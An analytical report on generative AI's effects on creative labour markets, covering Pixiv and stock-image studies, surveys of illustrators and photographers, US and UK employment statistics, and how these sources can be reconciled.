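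Some illustrators on Pixiv, where viewers search by tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", tried to avoid competing with AI images. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags attracted the most AI images had taken about 20% of their tags from the most flooded tenth of all tags, and this share fell by about two percentage points. Other illustrators used those tags slightly more than before. The illustrators whose subjects were most flooded also covered more subjects, for example by adding Naruto to Pokémon. Both changes were small, and even after the launch the average illustrator in this group covered fewer than 1.25 subjects a month. Illustrators who switch to unpopular tags face fewer AI images, but fewer people search for those tags.

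If human uploads fell by 11.3% and AI supplied 22% of the new total, Pixiv had about 14% more new illustrations for viewers than it would have had without the generator. Viewers who want human work have to filter for it, which works only if creators label AI images honestly. Pixiv has required those labels since late October 2022, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), and bans AI images from Fanbox, the linked subscription site where many illustrators earn money. It also restricted mass uploads in May 2023, but Kim and colleagues' data end two months earlier, so they do not show whether the restriction helped.

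Other art sites show a similar turnover. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) reports that uploads by established artists fell and uploads by newcomers rose on DeviantArt and on Danbooru, an anime image archive. But established artists gradually leave any site, and the paper has no comparison group to separate those departures from the effect of AI.

### A stock site that admitted AI images

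The site in Goldberg and Lam's study sells pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 it announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect about six months later. Sellers must label AI images, and the site suspends the accounts of sellers who lie about this. It does not allow AI images that show real brands, because of copyright concerns.

Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search keywords as separate small markets, covering 3.28 million images from 62,124 artists. They compared keywords such as "tennis ball", where AI images could enter, with brand names such as "Starbucks", where they could not. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives updated estimates.

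| Change relative to branded keywords | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The first column converts the 2025 paper's logarithms into percentages. Some of them appear unconverted as percentages in the paper's introduction, so the Stanford summary, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), reports only 78% more images and 39% more sales. The estimates for the whole market changed a lot between versions, but the estimated loss of human sales stayed close to 30%.

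In the 2026 version, the number of artists working without AI and their total sales fell by almost the same proportion, so those who stayed each sold about as many images as the average artist had before. But they each made about 20% more images to do so (0.85 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.20). Goldberg and Lam also infer from rising image quality that the weaker artists left. If they are right, the artists who stayed must have lost sales too, because losing weak sellers should have raised the average. These figures are rough because the estimates are averages over many keywords.

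The 29% fall in artists working without AI includes artists who switched to AI as well as those who left the site. Competition on the site doesn't explain all of the fall. In the first six months after the announcement, when AI images were not yet on sale there, the number of new images made without AI fell by about 14% and the number of artists by about 16%. Some sellers probably left because they expected to lose out to AI images, or spent the time learning to use the new tools.

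Goldberg and Lam also know only whether an image had sold at least once, not how often, and 73% of images had never sold. They think most of the rest sold only once, since buyers want pictures that nobody else has used. But if a photographer's most popular picture used to sell fifty times a year and now sells ten, their data would show no change.

Artists who moved to the protected markets could also distort the comparison. If photographers switched from tennis balls to Starbucks shops, the branded keywords would grow because of AI, and the estimated loss elsewhere would be too large. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to branded keywords whose images looked least like the others, and found largely similar results.

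Buyers seem to have gained, since they bought many more images at the same prices. The quality of new images rose 10% in the 2026 version. The 2025 paper measured quality by how well an image matched what had sold before AI arrived. That is a reasonable guide for a business that wants a pleasant picture for a leaflet, but a poor one for a buyer who wants something new. Goldberg finds that AI images have a narrow range of looks, while images made without AI have moved into niches. Buyers may therefore see less variety than the number of new images suggests.

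Model releases, the signed permissions that sellers need for pictures of people, seem to have protected photographers a little. In markets that mostly show people, the number of artists working without AI fell by 20%, compared with 24% in other markets. But many AI images still entered these markets, and total production of new images grew faster than in other markets.

### Surveys of lost work

Earlier studies of freelance platforms found fewer posts for image work, but platform data leave out work that illustrators do directly for publishers and magazines, so they do not show how an illustrator's commissions or total income changed. Professional associations have asked their members about these changes instead.

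The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators in November 2026. It found that 46% had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32% in 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). This is a rise of 14 percentage points, not 14% as Corrêa de Brito (2026) states in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*.

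More than half of the illustrators said their income had fallen over the past year. Of those who could estimate their losses to AI, more than half had lost at least £2,500 and 40% had lost at least £5,000. Clients had also sent 62% of the illustrators AI images as part of a brief, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one.

Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. Since about 46% of all respondents had lost work, these shares imply that about 42% of respondents belonged to the first group. If only 20% had, and the rates within each group were the same, the overall figure would have been 41%. A change in the mix of respondents can therefore move the result by several points from one year to the next.

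In a January 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. About 600 of the association's roughly 3,000 members responded. The share was the same in 2025, but the average loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026).

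A few very large losses can produce an average of £34,900, as when nine photographers lose £5,000 each and a tenth loses £304,000. PetaPixel also reports a total loss of £1,012 million. At £34,900 each, that would require about 29,000 photographers, nearly ten times the association's membership, so the total must be either an extrapolation to a much larger profession or a mistake. Meanwhile, respondents' incomes rose 10% over the year.

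The Freelance League of Japan's survey found the lowest share of creative workers who had lost income to AI, about 12%. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 62.9% of respondents did not use AI tools and had no plans to.

### Who answers, and how they know

The Association of Illustrators' survey *AI and the Future of Illustration* is open to illustrators whom AI has not affected, but those who have lost work to AI have more reason to spend ten minutes on it. The invitation opens by mentioning reduced fees, shorter deadlines, AI images in commissions and imitation of illustrators' styles. It says the association will use the results in campaigning and in talks with government, and adds, "The more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes." The association also asks readers to share the link, so nobody can calculate a response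 rate.

The photographers' survey had a 20% response rate, which makes it possible to calculate how much the result could depend on who chose to answer. About 348 of the 600 respondents (58%) had lost work. The table shows how likely members who had lost work, and those who had not, would need to have been to respond for the survey to produce that figure.

| True share of all members who lost work | Response rate of those who had | Response rate of those who had not |
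|---|---|---|
| 58% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 29% | 14% |
| 25% | 46% | 11% |
| 12% | 97% | 10% |

If affected members were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be about 40%. If they were four times as likely, it would be about 25%. A true share of 12% is hardly plausible, since nearly every affected member would have had to reply. The survey could also understate the share, because photographers who have left the profession are unlikely to be members.

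For a 2026 study, researchers surveyed 378 visual artists after verifying that each was a professional. The artists reported overwhelmingly negative effects from AI, including fewer job opportunities. Verification kept hobbyists out of the sample, but the results still leave out professionals who chose not to answer.

Respondents may also be wrong about why they lost a job. An illustrator can be fairly sure AI was the cause when a regular client says so, or when a magazine prints an AI picture in the illustrator's usual slot, but more often the client stops calling. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie says that budgets have been cut, agencies have lost contracts and publications have closed. Another illustrator in the article earned around £450 for a book cover fifteen years ago and now gets offers of £350. The Association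 of Illustrators itself warns against blaming AI alone. Illustrators who blame AI for all their lost work will report too many losses to it, while those a publisher never contacted because an editor had already generated the cover will report too few.

The associations also have a cause to promote. Both British bodies contributed to a joint campaign report on AI, which draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* Software companies have the opposite interest. Adobe, which sells AI image tools, surveyed nearly 2,000 creatives in the United States, Britain and Japan for *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) and found that most were neither enthusiasts nor opponents.

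### Why 12% and 58% can both be true

The Japanese survey was about lost income and the British one was about lost commissions, and someone can lose a commission without earning less that year. The table divides 100 hypothetical photographers into four groups.

| What happened during the year | Photographers |
|---|---|
| Lost no commission to AI | 42 |
| Lost one and found other work to replace it | 30 |
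| Lost one, but higher fees elsewhere made up for it | 16 |
| Lost one and earned less as a result | 12 |

A survey would report 58% if it measured lost work but 12% if it measured lost income. The British results fit this pattern, since many photographers lost work in a year when respondents' incomes rose. The two countries' surveys also reached different kinds of creative workers, which may explain part of the gap.

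The share of British illustrators who report losing work to AI has risen. In January 2024, a quarter of the illustrators surveyed by the Society of Authors said they had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The survey had 787 respondents, not all of them illustrators, who made up at most 6% of the society's 12,500 members. The illustrators' association put the share of illustrators who had lost work at 32% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. Different people answered each time, but the increase is so large that changes in the sample probably don't explain all of it.

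Income figures look less alarming. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little fall in artists' earnings up to 2023 in official American data. But the full-time median can rise without anyone earning more if the worst-paid full-time illustrators take other jobs and draw part-time.

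Before mentioning AI, a better survey would ask for the number and value of a person's invoices in each of the last few years. It would then ask which client most recently stopped commissioning them, what that client uses now, and how the respondent found out.

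## Salaried designers and the official employment figures

Surveys of illustrators depend on who chooses to answer, and platform data leave out salaried workers. Government employment counts avoid both problems, although the main American one omits the self-employed.

### Graphic designers on American payrolls

Every May, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many graphic designers work for an employer.

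| May | Graphic designers on payrolls | Change in a year | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 211,890 | | $57,990 |
| 2023 | 212,720 | +0.4% | about $58,900 |
| 2024 | 214,260 | +0.7% | $61,300 |
| 2025 | 197,830 | −7.7% | $62,960 |

The number of salaried graphic designers barely changed in the first two years after image generators arrived, then fell by 16,430 in one year. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 estimate has a standard error of 0.7%, so sampling alone would rarely change the count by more than about 2% from one year to the next.

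The timing of the fall is harder to determine because each estimate pools about three years of employers' responses. If all the responses counted equally, a 7.7% fall would mean that employers in the newest third of the sample reported about 23% fewer designers than those in the third it replaced. New job titles could explain part of such an abrupt drop after two years of slight growth. The occupation excludes web and digital interface designers, so a designer who takes on more website work could leave the count without losing a job.

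Designers' pay rose fastest at the bottom of the scale between 2022 and 2025. The 10th percentile rose 11.5%, from $35,430 to $39,520, while the median rose 8.6% and the 90th percentile rose 4%. This is weak evidence that the job losses fell on junior designers. Cutting the lowest-paid jobs would produce this pattern even if nobody got a raise, but low-wage workers in many American industries also got larger raises than others in the years after the pandemic.

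### The ten-year projection

The Bureau projects that the number of graphic designers will grow 2.1% from 2024 to 2034, from 265,900 to 271,500, compared with 3.1% for all occupations. These figures include the self-employed. The payroll count has since fallen by nearly three times the projected gain of 5,600 jobs.

The Bureau also projects about 20,000 openings for graphic designers a year, or 200,000 over the decade. Only 5,600 of those come from growth, and the rest come from people retiring or changing occupation. Employers could therefore shrink the occupation without dismissing anyone. If they left one opening in ten unfilled, the occupation would lose about 14,400 jobs instead of gaining 5,600.

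The Bureau of Labor Statistics is slightly more cautious about creative work in its newer projections, for 2025 to 2035. It expects jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media to grow 1.5%, compared with 3.5% for all jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls AI's possible effects on employment highly uncertain. It also says that the AI exposure categories it published alongside the projections do not separate work that AI could take over from work that AI could help people do. Nossi College of Art & Design's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* reports the Bureau's view that AI may reduce companies' need to contract freelance graphic designers.

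### The loss of 200,000 creative jobs

American employers in media, film and the arts have cut more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year, according to Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses of similar intensity and length.

Few of these jobs were in graphic design firms. More than 100,000 were in film and sound recording and more than 70,000 in written publishing, leaving roughly 30,000 for everything else. Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, used the same agency's data and found 120,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, 40,000 in publishing and 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming. Her publishing figure stops in 2025, which may be why it is lower. Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told her he was not sure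 Politano's numbers were right.

These are counts by industry, so a designer on a magazine's staff is part of the publishing total. Politano describes the recent losses in graphic design as unusual after calmer years, but the Voronoi chart shows graphic design firms losing jobs since 2000. Both could be right if the industry shrank quickly after 2008, steadied, and then began to shrink again.

Politano does not claim to know how many of the job losses AI caused. Media companies say little about their use of AI, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly because admitting it could weaken their copyrights. He also names other causes, including mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and audiences moving to social media. Wilkins (2026) reports the same count in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, a headline that attributes the losses to AI without qualification.

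Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. According to Gioino, performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years. This comparison is an informal difference-in-differences, which assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without AI. They probably would not have, because theatres and stadiums were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022 and had more room to grow than film. Employment in film and TV production had also peaked in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and writers and actors went on strike in 2023. Shoot days in Los Angeles fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

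### Makridis on artists' earnings

Christos Makridis of Arizona State University finds much less evidence of harm in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*. He uses difference-in-differences to compare artistic occupations with high and low exposure to language models before and after late 2022.

According to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT*, the published study uses several American datasets from 2017 to 2024, including the Bureau's survey of employers, a large household survey that covers the self-employed, and a panel that Gallup began asking about AI at work in 2023.

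- **Earnings:** The more exposed occupations had no clear relative fall. Most estimates are close to zero, and some are slightly positive.
- **Employment:** The results vary with the method. Some suggest weaker growth in the more exposed occupations, but with wide margins of error.
- **Hours:** Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Makridis suggests that artists may be trying out more versions and spending more time on coordination without earning more.

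In the Gallup data, artists mostly used AI for ideas, drafts, learning and small tasks. Makridis interprets his results as a change in what artists do rather than a replacement of artists. He also warns that his data cover only the early period, and that employers can cut staff and contracts before wages change.

The exposure score is a serious weakness in the case of graphic designers because it concerns language models. If AI cut illustrators' earnings as much as copywriters', comparing the two would not show either loss.

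Another weakness is that the data end in 2024, and the number of graphic designers on payrolls was still growing slightly in May of that year. Average earnings also leave out illustrators who have left the profession.

### What the Otis College report can rule out

Creative employment in California fell by about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025, from 848,000 to 734,000. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College, an art and design college in Los Angeles, concludes that AI was not responsible.

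The first comes from a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in jobs into national, industry and regional parts. The table shows how this works for an invented industry with 100,000 jobs in California.

| Part | What happened | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| National | All American employment grew 3% | +3,000 |
| Industry | The industry shrank 7% nationally, 10 points worse than all employment | −10,000 |
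| Regional | The industry shrank 14% in California, 7 points worse than nationally | −7,000 |
| Total | | −14,000 |

Otis College attributes 57,000 of the 114,000 lost jobs to regional factors and the other half to broader industry trends. The regional losses are consistent with California's high costs. Prices there are about 11% above the national average, and housing costs are more than 50% above it.

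But AI tools are available nationwide, so if they had caused the industry's entire national decline, those losses would appear in the table's second row, not the third. The finding that half the losses were specific to California therefore leaves open how much AI contributed to the other half. The researchers checked whether California did worse in industries more exposed to AI, as it might have if its firms had adopted AI sooner, and found no such pattern. That check covers only the losses specific to California.

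The second argument is that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the state's economy, while less exposed ones such as acting and dancing shrank. This is a more direct test, and the result held for three exposure scores. This pattern would be hard to explain if AI were already replacing creative workers in general.

However, the exposed group includes software developers as well as writers and artists. New media, which covers much of the technology industry, makes up a quarter of California's creative employment. A group of 60 developers and 40 designers would still grow 2% if developers' jobs grew 10% and designers' jobs fell 10%.

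The scores don't fit image work well either. One measures how many tasks a language model could substantially automate. Another is based on whether ten kinds of AI application relate to the abilities an occupation needs, and uses data from 2020, before public image generators existed. The third is based on ratings of work activities and dates from 2023.

Otis College took its occupational figures from a national household survey. The survey includes the self-employed, but it counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. An illustrator who has gone from ten clients to one can still count as employed. Commissions could therefore fall a long way before the employment figures fell.

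The researchers also interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software. None said AI had replaced an entire role. The owner of a visual effects company said one television production needed 15 artists to correct AI's work, which cancelled out the savings. But a video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only suggestions about "great tools" to use instead. Another kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable. So AI may have affected jobs a little more than the report's conclusion suggests, and interviews with people who still have work would tend to miss that effect.

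### Streaming, agency mergers and weak hiring

Even if AI did cut some jobs, many of them would have disappeared anyway for other reasons. Otis College attributes the fall in film work mainly to the end of the streaming boom, when platforms cut their heavy spending on new programmes. Cloud Y (2026), in *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs*, also argues that payroll data do not support blaming ChatGPT for job losses in the information sector, which includes film, publishing and broadcasting.

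Graphic designers are more likely to be affected by changes in advertising. Advertisers have moved money from television, radio and print to digital formats that are shorter and cheaper to make, and large agencies have merged. Two agencies that merge may need only one production studio. A designer who loses a job this way looks the same in the statistics as one whose work went to AI.

Creative Bloq's *creative job losses are rising and we need to talk about it* presents the 7,000 jobs cut by WPP, the British advertising group, as an example of AI destroying creative work. But an agency group can also cut jobs because clients leave or because it merges offices, and the total does not show how many jobs WPP cut for each reason.

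Weak hiring across the economy is another possible explanation for the fall in design jobs, but it is not fully separate from AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States instead of raising unemployment. If so, subtracting the general slowdown from the fall in design jobs would also subtract some of AI's effect.

The Bureau publishes its count of designers by industry, so a researcher could help tell these explanations apart by checking which industries lost the 16,430 jobs. More than half of American graphic designers work outside design firms, advertising agencies and printers, for employers such as universities and manufacturers. Agency mergers and the end of the streaming boom would have little effect on design jobs there, while AI and weak hiring could reduce them everywhere. If universities and manufacturers cut designers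 much faster than their other office staff, AI would be a more plausible cause than a general slump.

### Adobe's job posts and the people training for creative work

The most optimistic recent figures come from Adobe, which sells AI design tools and has an interest in showing that they are compatible with job growth. *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that American job posts for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. The share that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%.

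The two counts come from different sources. In September, the researchers searched the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble and collected about 28,000 posts that mentioned creative software. Indeed then changed its policies, so they got the roughly 25,000 April posts from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts collected | about 28,000 | about 25,000 | −11% |
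| Posts for creative professionals | about 10,500 | about 11,300 | +8% |
| Creative professionals' share | 38% | 45% | +7 points |

A difference of 800 posts could easily come from the change in data source. One company may classify a "marketing designer" as creative work while another classifies the same job as marketing. The months compared also fall at different points in the hiring year, and not every post leads to a hire. Adobe acknowledges that it has only a six-month comparison, but it lists rising creative hiring as its first key finding.

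If the figures are right, larger employers account for all the growth. Medium-sized and large companies' share of the posts rose from 64% to 69%. That means the number of posts from these companies rose by about 16%, while the number from small businesses and sole traders fell by about 7%. One would expect this if small firms had begun to make their own graphics. Several designers told Adobe they were getting less social media work because some clients now generate it themselves and accept adequate rather than good results.

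Adobe also estimates that about twelve million Americans are training to move into creative work, roughly three times the number of existing creative professionals and creative students combined. "Training" could mean anything from a degree to an evening of video tutorials. Adobe surveyed 300 people in training in each of eleven countries, and based the American figure on how many people it had to screen to find them. About 93% want to switch from another kind of job, and 56% have no formal creative education.

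Few of the people who intend to make the move within two years can expect a salaried job. According to Adobe's compilation of Bureau data, nine creative occupations, from art directors to film editors, together have about 64,900 openings a year. That would be about 130,000 openings over the two years, or one for every 92 people. If only a tenth of those people are serious, there would still be nine for every opening. The comparison is rough because the nine occupations leave out photographers, among others.

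Many of the people who don't find a job may try freelancing instead, which they can start without being hired. The added competition could lower freelance fees even if AI took no work. Since 77% of these people consider AI very or extremely important to their plans, AI may be encouraging some of them to compete with working designers.

### Why freelance work can fall while payrolls hold

Studies of freelance platforms found losses within a year of the first image generators, but the number of salaried designers did not fall until at least two years later. These findings are compatible because a company can cut freelance work much faster than staff.

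A company that no longer needs a freelancer to resize banners can stop ordering the work without giving notice or paying severance. Cutting salaried staff is slower and more expensive, so many employers wait for people to leave. If 12% of a company's designers leave each year and it replaces none of them, the team takes about three years to shrink by 30%.

The next table uses invented numbers for a company whose staff designers can take over its freelancers' work. The company keeps its staff as long as there is enough work for them.

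| Hours of design work needed a month | Staff | Freelancers | Change in freelance hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, before AI | 700 | 300 | |
| 900 | 700 | 200 | −33% |
| 800 | 700 | 100 | −67% |
| 700 | 700 | 0 | −100% |
| 600 | 600, after some designers leave | 0 | −100% |

When AI saves a fifth of the hours, the freelancers lose two-thirds of their work and the payroll does not change. The staff lose work only after the freelancers have lost all of theirs. Payroll counts for 2023 and 2024 could therefore look healthy even if AI was already saving companies a lot of design work. The fall by May 2025 could mean that some employers had no freelance work left to cut and had begun cutting staff work, but it could equally be a result of the hiring slowdown.

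Staff designers also do work that is harder to hand to AI, because it depends on knowing which version of the logo the chief executive dislikes, what the legal department will reject and why last year's campaign failed. Freelancers often work from a written brief that leaves such things out, and a brief complete enough for a stranger is closer to being complete enough for an AI model. When a company starts using AI, someone also has to check the results, and an employee who knows the brand is a more natural choice for that job.

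AI can also lead companies to bring work in-house. A company that used to pay a freelancer $300 a month for social media images may now ask a marketing assistant to make them. The payroll count stays the same, but the freelancer loses $3,600 a year. If the company has enough of this work to hire a full-time designer, the payroll count rises while several freelancers lose a client. Ramp's records show businesses moving away from freelance platforms, but not who now does the work.

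The reverse can also happen when employers dismiss people and then hire them back by the project. The number of jobs in Britain's creative industries fell from 2,419,000 in 2023 to 2,409,000 in 2024, after eleven years of growth, according to Bristol Creative Industries' *Creative industries sees drop in employee jobs and rise in self-employed roles* (2025). Employee jobs fell by 31,000, or 1.8%, while self-employed jobs rose by 21,000, or 3.1%. These government figures include software, so they are a poor guide to design alone.

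Self-employment can rise without freelancers having more work. A designer who loses a studio job and finds two small clients moves from employee to self-employed in the figures, and the total number of jobs stays the same. If 21,000 people had made that move and each earned half their old salary, Britain's creative workers would have lost the equivalent of 10,500 full salaries.
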